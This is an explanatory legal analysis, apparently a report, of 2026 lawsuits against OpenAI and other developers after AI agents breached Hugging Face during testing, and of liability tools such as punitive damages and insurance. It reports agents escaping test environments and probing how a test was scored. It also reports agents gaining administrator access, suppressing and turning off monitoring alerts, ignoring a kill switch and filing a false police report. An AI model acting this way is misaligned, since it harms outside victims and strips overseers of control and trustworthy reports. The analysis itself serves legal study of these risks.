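An independent METR investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were trying more to find out how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

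Plaintiffs have since brought five main actions, all of them in state courts. Some cover much more than the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Plaintiff and defendant | Main legal ground | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman (motion in a case begun in June) | Consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | No new models without independent safeguards |
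| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology against OpenAI | Unfair competition | An end to unauthorised access and unfair practices |
| 14 October | Eight states against OpenAI, each in its own courts | Marketing ChatGPT as safe | Reportedly, no self-improving models unless aligned |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits against five developers | Unfair competition | An injunction |
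| 16 November | California against OpenAI | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Safer testing, penalties, surrender of profits |

### A plaintiff that nobody hacked

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI over the breach under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To show that a practice is unlawful, a plaintiff can rely on a violation of another statute, and LASST relies on California's law against computer intrusion. Hugging Face is not the plaintiff in any of these cases.

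The borrowed law requires knowledge, which is hard to show when no human chose the target. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's allegation that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding finding out. As evidence, LASST points out that OpenAI had turned off the models' cyber guardrails and given the agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way.

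This evidence makes it easy to believe that OpenAI knew its agents would try to hack something, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone knew they would hack a real company. LASST would have a stronger case if it could prove its further allegation, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. If it cannot prove knowledge, it can still argue that OpenAI's conduct was "unfair". It argues that OpenAI makes other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, and mentions a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

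LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue, a requirement called standing. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to responding to the incident, which may be enough. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna over a policy that restricted patients' choice of doctor, because the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy. But the court did not count time spent preparing the lawsuit. LASST's work is bringing lawsuits, so its response to the incident may be hard to separate from its preparation for the case.

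Federal courts are stricter about standing. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by researching and campaigning against something it opposes. A nonprofit therefore has good reason to prefer a California court and a California statute.

A private plaintiff cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST did not ask for money. It wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing such access, and from unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. The part about computers largely repeats what the statute already forbids. A judge could still punish a breach as contempt of court, but the parties would again dispute whether OpenAI acted knowingly. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Lotz he hoped an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops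 AI.

OpenAI cannot simply blame the agents, because AB 316 rules that out in California. It can still argue that it did not know.

### Florida asks to tie OpenAI to the mast

*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is seeking a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In the same motion, he asks the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention. He cited the Hugging Face breach, attempts to hack American government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal.

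In the motion, Florida argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed the injunction: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But OpenAI has called for mandatory national regulation, which would also bind its competitors. An order from a judge in Highlands County, Florida, would bind OpenAI but not Google or Anthropic, so OpenAI can consistently want the regulation and oppose the order.

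The motion also fits poorly with the rest of the lawsuit. Florida sued in June mainly over what ChatGPT does to its users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* mentions the suicide of a 16-year-old who had talked extensively to ChatGPT, and the chatbot's alleged use by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. To get a temporary injunction, a plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win at trial and that waiting would cause harm that money could not later repair. Even a judge who thought Florida would win on ChatGPT's marketing might ask why that justified stopping work on the next model. The state would do better to rely on its negligence and public nuisance claims, which could cover dangerous development as well as misleading advertisements.

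The parties first fought over which court should hear the case. *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that OpenAI argued for federal court and that Florida called this argument "frivolous" and "preposterous". Uthmeier filed the September motion in state court, so Florida seems to have won this dispute. It took months, during which OpenAI could continue developing models.

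### Eight states and one ambitious request

On 14 October, eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They alleged that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at serious risk, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

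These states reportedly also want an order against self-improving models unless the models are aligned, meaning that they reliably act as people intend. If so, this is the closest any plaintiff has come to asking a court to govern self-improvement directly. But the request is unlikely to be central to their cases. Myrow, in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, distinguishes these cases from California's suit because they concern risks to young people who use ChatGPT.

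A judge would find such an order hard to apply. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned, and a model that behaves well in every available test may behave differently elsewhere. An order requiring a specific test by a named outside body would be easier to enforce, but passing that test would not prove the model was aligned.

### The developers' own words

The nonprofits' lawsuit has the most defendants: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Whitmer is one of their lawyers, and they rely on the same Unfair Competition Law.

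Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* describes several incidents beyond Hugging Face. In one, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. In another, Claude got around a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. An OpenAI agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. The plaintiffs argue that the companies do not understand their systems, cannot reliably control them and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

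Much of their evidence about catastrophe comes from the defendants. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and Google DeepMind published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

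Relying on the companies' own warnings is clever, because the companies can hardly tell a judge that those warnings are absurd. The plaintiffs write that the defendants "are not wrong". But admitting that an activity is dangerous is not admitting that it is illegal, and Altman's 2015 remark is weak evidence that a 2026 test was careless. The companies could also argue that they issued the warnings because they take safety seriously. The warnings help the plaintiffs most on foreseeability, since a company that has predicted loss of control for ten years cannot easily claim that it came as a surprise.

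Standing is also harder to show here. LASST can at least point to one incident and the work it caused, but the four nonprofits would have to connect their own lost money or property to each of five companies, some of which appear much less often in the list of incidents than OpenAI.

### California against OpenAI

California's Unfair Competition Law lets the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sue on the public's behalf without having lost anything himself, and ask for civil penalties. He began a formal investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena, and filed his lawsuit in San Francisco on 16 November. It was the first by a state specifically over the alleged cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

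Bonta rejects the idea that the agents were beyond human responsibility. He complained that accounts of the breach had evoked "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok", and called the breach "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. He treats it as an ordinary case of a company that cut corners. LASST, by contrast, alleges that the agents acted knowingly. Bonta's version fits existing law more easily because it doesn't require a theory of what an agent can know.

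Bonta's unfair-competition claim alleges that OpenAI let agents enter other people's systems and misled the public about how safely it tested its models. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack, despite assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. A claim about misleading statements has a practical advantage because the court can compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct without first deciding how safe an AI laboratory has to be.

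The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that English courts applied to people who blocked highways or fouled rivers. In California, a public nuisance is one that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state does not have to identify each victim or add up their losses, and it can ask a court to order a danger removed before more people are hurt. The claim also does not depend on whether OpenAI had sold the models, so it avoids the gap in product liability for systems that a developer uses internally.

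The court has to weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state compares the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users with the value of *unsafe* testing. OpenAI will presumably prefer to compare it with the value of AI research, or of testing what a model can do before releasing it, and the court's choice of comparison could decide the claim.

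Courts have disagreed about whether companies can be held liable for public nuisance over products they sold. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a finding of public nuisance against three companies over lead paint that they or their predecessors had promoted for use in homes decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. The companies eventually settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, saying that public nuisance law was not meant to police how companies make and market products. The California ruling helps Bonta because his claim arises in that state, though computer intrusions are quite different from lead paint.

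California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. They could range from a serious intrusion to an agent that briefly ignored its limits. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

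The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each of the 700 agents as a violation would bring it to $3.5 million. Penalties for misleading statements can be much larger. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was that high because the trial judge had counted a very large number of individual communications.

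California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Its most important request, though, is for an order about how the company works. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) mentions monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

OpenAI does not deny that its agents attacked Hugging Face. It called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. It has also apologised for the Australian incident. The state says OpenAI admitted the 80 losses of control to it. OpenAI has said publicly that it has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

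OpenAI denies stonewalling investigators and told Myrow that it had briefed Bonta's office several times. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, which could be true even if the briefings took place.

The claim that OpenAI knew enough beforehand to be at fault is still an allegation. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that was hacked, told CBS News that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". That description helps OpenAI more than the state. But the legal test is whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

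A *New York Times* analysis carried by The Indian Express reports that some OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the security of its tests, and that the company ignored them. If Bonta can prove this in court, it may matter more than any argument about the nature of autonomous agents. The legal experts interviewed thought a developer could be liable when an agent hacks someone during the developer's own test, because no careless customer would share the blame. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, saw more difficulty when a model does something harmful for the first time. He warned that there could be "victims without perpetrators" where the law requires intent.

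OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. His objection has some merit, since Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations, and the nonprofits' complaint would make little sense if only OpenAI had the problem.

Pusateri's point is weak as a legal defence, however. In a 1932 case, two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. With working radios, their captains would have heard the weather forecast and taken shelter, but hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The point could even hurt OpenAI, since a laboratory cannot easily call a problem unforeseeable when every laboratory has identified it.

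This argument works better when applied to the remedy, since an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, even if it could send them a signal, as Myrow suggests.

### The federal inquiry and the warning to investors

The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, is investigating whether companies across the industry could be liable for harm to consumers. The inquiry became public on 30 September. Such investigations can take years, as Myrow notes, and often end in a settlement without a court ruling on the law.

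Fifteen states have separately demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the breach. They claim that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe poses "an imminent risk of substantial harm", according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office. The wording sounds like preparation for a lawsuit, because courts are much more willing to grant an injunction against imminent harm than distant harm.

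Bonta says that "the law is simple", but Anthropic has warned potential investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. In November, the nonprofits note, Anthropic added that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite.

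Bonta and Anthropic both have an interest in how settled the law sounds. Bonta, as a prosecutor, wants it to sound settled in his favour. Anthropic is selling shares, so it has to disclose serious risks, and investors who were warned will find it harder to sue later. Anthropic is closer to the truth on this point. It is fairly clear that *some* human or company can be liable for what an agent does, but nobody knows how courts will handle knowledge, foreseeability or losses on this scale.

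### Suing before the disaster

Suing to stop a superintelligence, unlike suing over a past break-in, means persuading a judge to act on something that has not happened yet. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were sceptical of this approach.

The closest precedent is a 2008 lawsuit in which two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The court dismissed the case, and an appeals court agreed in 2010 that "speculative fear of future harm" was not enough to give anyone standing to sue.

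The collider case would give an AI company only weak support. The physicists who ran the collider had published a safety review that found no danger, while the heads of AI companies say the danger is real. AI agents have also carried out actual intrusions, whereas nobody had ever made a small black hole by accident. And the collider case failed under federal standing rules, which do not bind California's courts.

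The break-ins still prove only part of what the nonprofits need to show. They are good evidence that agents will break into more computers, and a court could reasonably order precautions against further break-ins. To show that a later model will escape human control altogether, the nonprofits must rely on forecasts about which experts disagree. A judge might think a small chance of extinction is worse than a near-certain hacking incident but be much more comfortable issuing an order about the hacking.

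A narrow order could still reduce the larger risk, because a requirement that a company keep its agents inside a secure environment applies whether an escaped agent would steal a database or do something far worse.

### Could a judge supervise an AI laboratory?

Courts have stopped research before. In 1984 a federal judge halted a University of California experiment that would have released genetically altered bacteria onto potato plants to protect them from frost. The National Institutes of Health had approved the experiment without properly assessing its effects, which environmental law required, so the judge could order a delay until that was done without deciding whether the bacteria were dangerous. Researchers tested the bacteria outdoors in 1987.

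That judge was enforcing a procedure that Congress had already written. In the AI cases, the plaintiffs rely on general words such as "unfair" and "nuisance", and the judge would have to decide what safe testing requires. California courts can decline to hear an unfair-competition case if it would make them act as regulators. For this reason, an appeals court refused in 2007 to supervise staffing levels at a group of nursing homes, though another allowed a similar case to go ahead five years later. OpenAI could cite the 2007 decision to argue that security at a laboratory with many autonomous agents is also too complicated for a court to supervise.

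But judges do run complicated institutions when they think they have to. In 2006 a federal judge put a receiver in charge of medical care in California's prisons, and the arrangement was still in place nearly two decades later. A court could similarly appoint an expert to inspect OpenAI's testing environments and report back. The prison case is an encouraging sign that courts can do this kind of work, but it took a long time. By the time a judge had approved a detailed plan for OpenAI's 2026 models, the company might have moved on by several model generations.

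Plaintiffs can make a judge's job easier by proposing a standard that someone else has set. Florida would have an outside group approve safeguards. An individual plaintiff in Hawaii asked for a pause until OpenAI adopted measures it had itself proposed, including its promise to devote 20 percent of its resources to alignment and safety research. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* lists all the measures. A judge can check a percentage more easily than the safety of research, although a laboratory could spend a fifth of its budget on safety and still run a careless test.

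A lawsuit may be useful even if the court issues no order. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence before trial, might produce a fuller account of what happened. The public would then depend less on what OpenAI chooses to disclose. If the parties settle early, much of the evidence may never become public.

The plaintiffs easily found a defendant in OpenAI, which can be served with papers and has money, and none of them tried to sue an agent. It is much less clear what a court could order that would work. California wants OpenAI to monitor its agents better, but in October the company reported that agents inside its own systems had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*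 (2026). Even if OpenAI installed every monitor a court ordered, it might still not know what its agents were doing.

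## Where do duties placed on humans stop working?

A duty has little effect on a developer that could not pay for breaking it. Damages are meant to make a developer treat other people's losses as its own. For that to work, its expected liability, meaning the amount it would pay on average, has to equal the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. But a developer cannot pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is the probability multiplied by either the size of the harm or the value of its assets, whichever is smaller.

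Suppose a company worth $1 trillion wants to train a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. The company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability is only $100 million, and other people bear the remaining $900 million. If no court would survive the harm, the company's expected liability is zero.

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a defendant has too little reason to be careful or to stay out of a dangerous business. In his example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability the same as one that causes $30,000.

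Shavell also found that the problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose the company could halve the risk with an $80 million safeguard, preventing $500 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the safeguard would cut the company's expected liability from $100 million to $50 million, so the company would be better off without it. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so if a court would count the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would save the company the whole $100 million. This is an advantage of negligence when the harm could be enormous, but it depends on the court knowing which safeguards to expect. A $150 million safeguard would cost the company more than it saved under either rule.

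A company's market value also exaggerates what its victims could collect. Estimates before Anthropic's stock market listing put its value between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, but it had also committed to $475 billion of computing capacity over ten years, most of which it could not cancel. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi, puts its money on hand at about $131 billion. The rest of its value comes mostly from future profits that investors would no longer expect after a catastrophe. The prospect of losing that value might still deter shareholders, but none of the lost value would go to the victims.

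### Charging for the near miss

Weil, the law professor who wants strict liability for frontier AI, accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe of this size. He proposes collecting the money earlier through punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation to punish and deter.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives participants, and some of them fall ill and sue. A system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control, and might then have done much more harm. Weil would make the company pay for that larger risk as well as for the injuries.

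In the running example, punitive damages have to add the missing $900 million to the company's expected cost. If training the model also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a warning event like the drug trial, the damages for each event have to be $90 billion, since a hundredth of $90 billion is $900 million. A company worth $1 trillion could pay that, at least on paper, and would now face the full $1 billion of expected cost. The damages required per event depend heavily on how common warning events are.

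| Chance of a warning event (invented figures) | Punitive damages needed for each event |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $9 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $90 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $900 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $9 trillion |

At 1 in 1,000 the award takes almost everything the company has, and at 1 in 10,000 the company is judgment-proof again. Weil similarly calculates that with 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable one, but with 10 warnings they can cover a harm only 10 times as large.

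Human extinction is far outside that range. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Even at $10 million each, 8 billion lives come to $80,000 trillion. That is 80,000 times the company's assets, but the example has only 100 warnings for each catastrophe.

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's share:

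S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the plaintiff's punitive award. N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the company could have expected to cause. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

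If a warning event would do $50 million of damage and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, CT is $500,000. A victim with $10 million in losses and an average EP would then receive $900 million × 20, or $18 billion. Five such victims would share the full $90 billion.

This works only if CT is an expected figure. Weil suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done, which is reasonable for a product that is almost certain to hurt a few people. For a rare warning event, however, that method would set CT at $50 million. The five victims would share only $900 million, and the company would face a hundredth of the deterrent it needs.

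A reader of Weil's earlier post worried that companies would get rid of the warnings and leave the danger in place. The formula partly prevents this. A company that made warning events ten times rarer without making the catastrophe any less likely would pay ten times as much in punitive damages for each one, so it would save nothing on them. But if the company eliminated the warnings completely, or a system hid its intentions well enough, there would be no plaintiff and no award. Weil concedes that his scheme does little against dangers that give no warning, and he would consider requiring official approval in advance for those.

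### Would a court award $90 billion?

Under present American law, courts almost certainly could not base punitive damages on a risk that never materialised. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that there is no precedent for calculating them this way, and that courts award them only for malicious or reckless conduct. Courts could change both rules, but not easily for AI alone.

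The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a $145 million punitive award to a couple whose compensation was $1 million, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. In the running example, the ratio is 1,800 to 1. At 9 to 1, the victims would get $450 million in punitive damages.

In 1993 the same court let stand a $10 million punitive award in a case where the actual damage was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its target millions if it had succeeded. This precedent helps Weil's proposal, which also relies on harm that might have happened. But the defendant in that case was trying to cheat its target and cause that loss, while nobody at an AI company wants a catastrophe.

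Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his scheme. They could also act before the first lawsuit, while judges must wait for a case before they can announce a rule. If AI advanced very quickly, there might not be time for several years of appeals. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice and give companies fair notice of the formula, but it could not simply overrule the constitutional limit.

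Jurors would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had not happened, relying on expert witnesses who disagree enormously. If they thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award in the example would rise from $90 billion to $900 billion. Weil hopes that safety tests on models can narrow the range of estimates. The tests may help with specific dangers, such as a model's ability to attack power stations, but a jury would still have to guess how likely the model was to attack one.

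The Hugging Face breach looks like the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face has not brought any of the main lawsuits over it. A court can award punitive damages only if an injured party sues, and a company may have good commercial reasons not to sue one of the largest developers in its industry.

### Insurance, and what nuclear power teaches

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could train a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the company could afford. This would give a veto to insurers, who would have money at stake and would probably be more cautious than the company.

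The insurance would have to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If Shavell's defendant with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. Shavell (2005) analysed another remedy, barring people from a risky activity unless they have a minimum amount of assets. A minimum of $10 trillion would in effect ban the activity.

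Insurance can make people less careful, since somebody else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can more than make up for this by inspecting policyholders, charging risky ones more and refusing to cover the riskiest. He thinks this works best for rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because a company's customers do not punish it for those as they would for a bad product. He proposes a single specialised insurer for the leading AI developers, ideally one they own jointly, and would bar each developer from using an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for an AI insurance company but says it did not fund the research.

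The existing insurance market is far too small. In October 2025, OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Insurers have also been excluding AI from their ordinary business policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states by mid-2026. Anthropic told investors that it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities at any price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

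Nuclear power had a similar problem, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act makes a reactor's owner responsible for all nuclear damage to the public, removes most of the owner's legal defences after a severe release, and limits total liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the figures for a single accident at a large reactor.

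| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The damaged plant's insurer | Up to $500 million |
| The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | Up to $15.0 billion |
| The same owners, through a 5 percent surcharge | About $0.8 billion |
| Whoever Congress chooses | Anything above about $16.3 billion |

The owners owe their $158 million only if an accident somewhere in the country exhausts the first $500 million. They then pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims of a very bad accident might wait more than six years for all of it. No accident has yet gone beyond the first layer. Insurers paid about $71 million over the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes adjusters advancing living expenses to evacuated families.

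The public bears any damage above the limit. The Act does not specify a source for further compensation, and Congress could decide to provide none. For reactors too small to join the shared layer, the government pays for damage above the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million. It also covers the whole liability of the contractors who run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

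*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) identifies civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Weil rejects the nuclear model because a limit on liability makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing disasters. The running example supports him, since a $16.3 billion limit would cut the company's expected liability from $100 million to $1.63 million.

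But the Act was never the only safeguard, because reactors also need licences and have government inspectors. The shared layer also gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own institute to inspect reactors, partly because the owners understood that another accident could ruin them all.

An AI version would have far fewer companies to share the bill. If five developers each owed $100 billion after an accident at any one of them, they would raise $500 billion, a twentieth of the harm in the example. Speakers on the October 2026 panel that Keith covered added that different companies' systems may have the same vulnerabilities. A flaw that caused a disaster at one developer might then cause disasters at all five, while each was relying on the others to pay.

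### Models that anyone can change

Insurance depends on there being a company to insure, but some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and alter it. One stranger could remove a published model's safeguards, another could train it to break into computers, and a third could use it to attack a hospital.

The third has the clearest duty, which lasts as long as they can switch the model off, but they may be anonymous or have no money. The other two should have considered the likely consequences when they made their changes, and may be just as hard to find. The original developer is easy to find and probably rich, but it lost all control over the copies when it published them. It therefore had to meet its duty before publication, by considering what strangers were likely to do with the model and withholding it if the likely harm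 was serious enough.

The developer can hardly claim to be surprised that someone removed the safeguards. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. A court might still decide that the choices of three strangers had broken the causal link between the developer and the harm to the hospital, particularly if the attack depended on skills the original model lacked.

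A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would help with part of this. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), a business that deploys and substantially modifies an AI system would have the same liability as a developer. If the business and the developer both contributed to the harm, the hospital could recover the full amount from either one and leave them to settle their shares. This would protect victims when one is bankrupt or missing. It would also give developers a strong reason to stop publishing capable models, which supporters of open models would consider a serious drawback.

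Lawsuits could not hold a developer liable for some of the harm it indirectly contributes to. Weil thinks Meta's release of Llama 3.1 in 2024 plausibly helped other companies catch up with the leading developers. If that pushed one of those developers into releasing a system carelessly, the victims could sue that developer but not Meta.

### Developers abroad

A foreign developer can owe damages to the people it hurts, but a court can seize only assets within its reach. In March 2025, a federal judge ordered China and several Chinese institutions to pay Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the Covid pandemic. None of them defended the case, and Missouri had to look for Chinese assets to seize.

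Countries could agree by treaty to enforce one another's judgments, as Weil suggests. This would not help much against a government developer, since states are generally immune from such lawsuits and their officials worry more about politics than about damages. It would also do nothing about developers whose own country refused to sign, and developers in strict countries might move there.

People who deal with the foreign developer still have duties that local courts can enforce. A chip supplier can check its customer before shipping, and a hospital can investigate a foreign system before connecting it to patients' records. A cloud company that rents computers to the developer has a duty that lasts longer, because it can cut the developer off at any time. These duties are useless if the developer has its own chips and attacks from its own data centre. Then only the developer's own government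 can stop it, and the injured country has to rely on diplomacy.

### A system that its owner cannot stop

In one of the 2026 incidents, an OpenAI agent ignored its "kill switch" and got past several other safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Someone eventually had to stop it by hand. A manual shutdown would not have worked if the agent had already copied itself to strangers' computers in a dozen countries.

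The most important duty required the owner, before deciding to run the system, to have a reliable way of stopping it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would let a judge halt a model that posed a serious near-term risk of escaping its developer's control. To work, such an order would have to come before the model escaped.

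The owner still has duties after losing control, but different ones. American law requires the owner of a sunken ship to mark the wreck immediately, with a buoy by day and a light at night, so that other ships do not hit it. The owner may be unable to raise the ship, but can still warn people where it is. A developer that had lost control of a system could warn everyone at risk, explain how the system works and hand over whatever might help to find it. These duties start when control fails, and carrying them out helps less the longer the developer waits.

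As the owner loses power over the system, other people may gain it. An escaped program needs computers to run on, and possibly money to rent them. Hosting companies and banks could cut it off if they knew which accounts it was using, so the law could require them to act once somebody had identified those accounts to them. But the system might pay its bills on time and look like any other customer.

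The owner might also go bankrupt and leave the system running. Oil companies have gone bankrupt and left wells unplugged, and in 2021 Congress set aside $4.7 billion to plug and clean up abandoned wells. Regulators try to avoid this public cost by making companies deposit money before they drill. A similar deposit could pay for a search for an escaped AI system, but the system would not stay in one place as a well does.

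### The human who takes the blame

The philosopher David Danks warns that people who are supposed to oversee an AI system may become scapegoats if they have no real means of preventing its errors. A company can put an employee in front of a screen, call this human oversight, and blame the employee when something goes wrong.

A fatal accident in Arizona shows how this can happen. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving, and had not designed that software to alert the driver to an emergency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

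She was only partly a scapegoat, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But she had no say over the brakes, the missing alert or Uber's decision to have one person in the car instead of two, and the people who did have a say faced no criminal charge.

AI agents make the employee's position much harder. Reading the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack at ten seconds each would take nearly five working weeks, but the attack lasted two and a half days. Prosecuting an employee for missing the important message would be unfair and would not make the next attack less likely.

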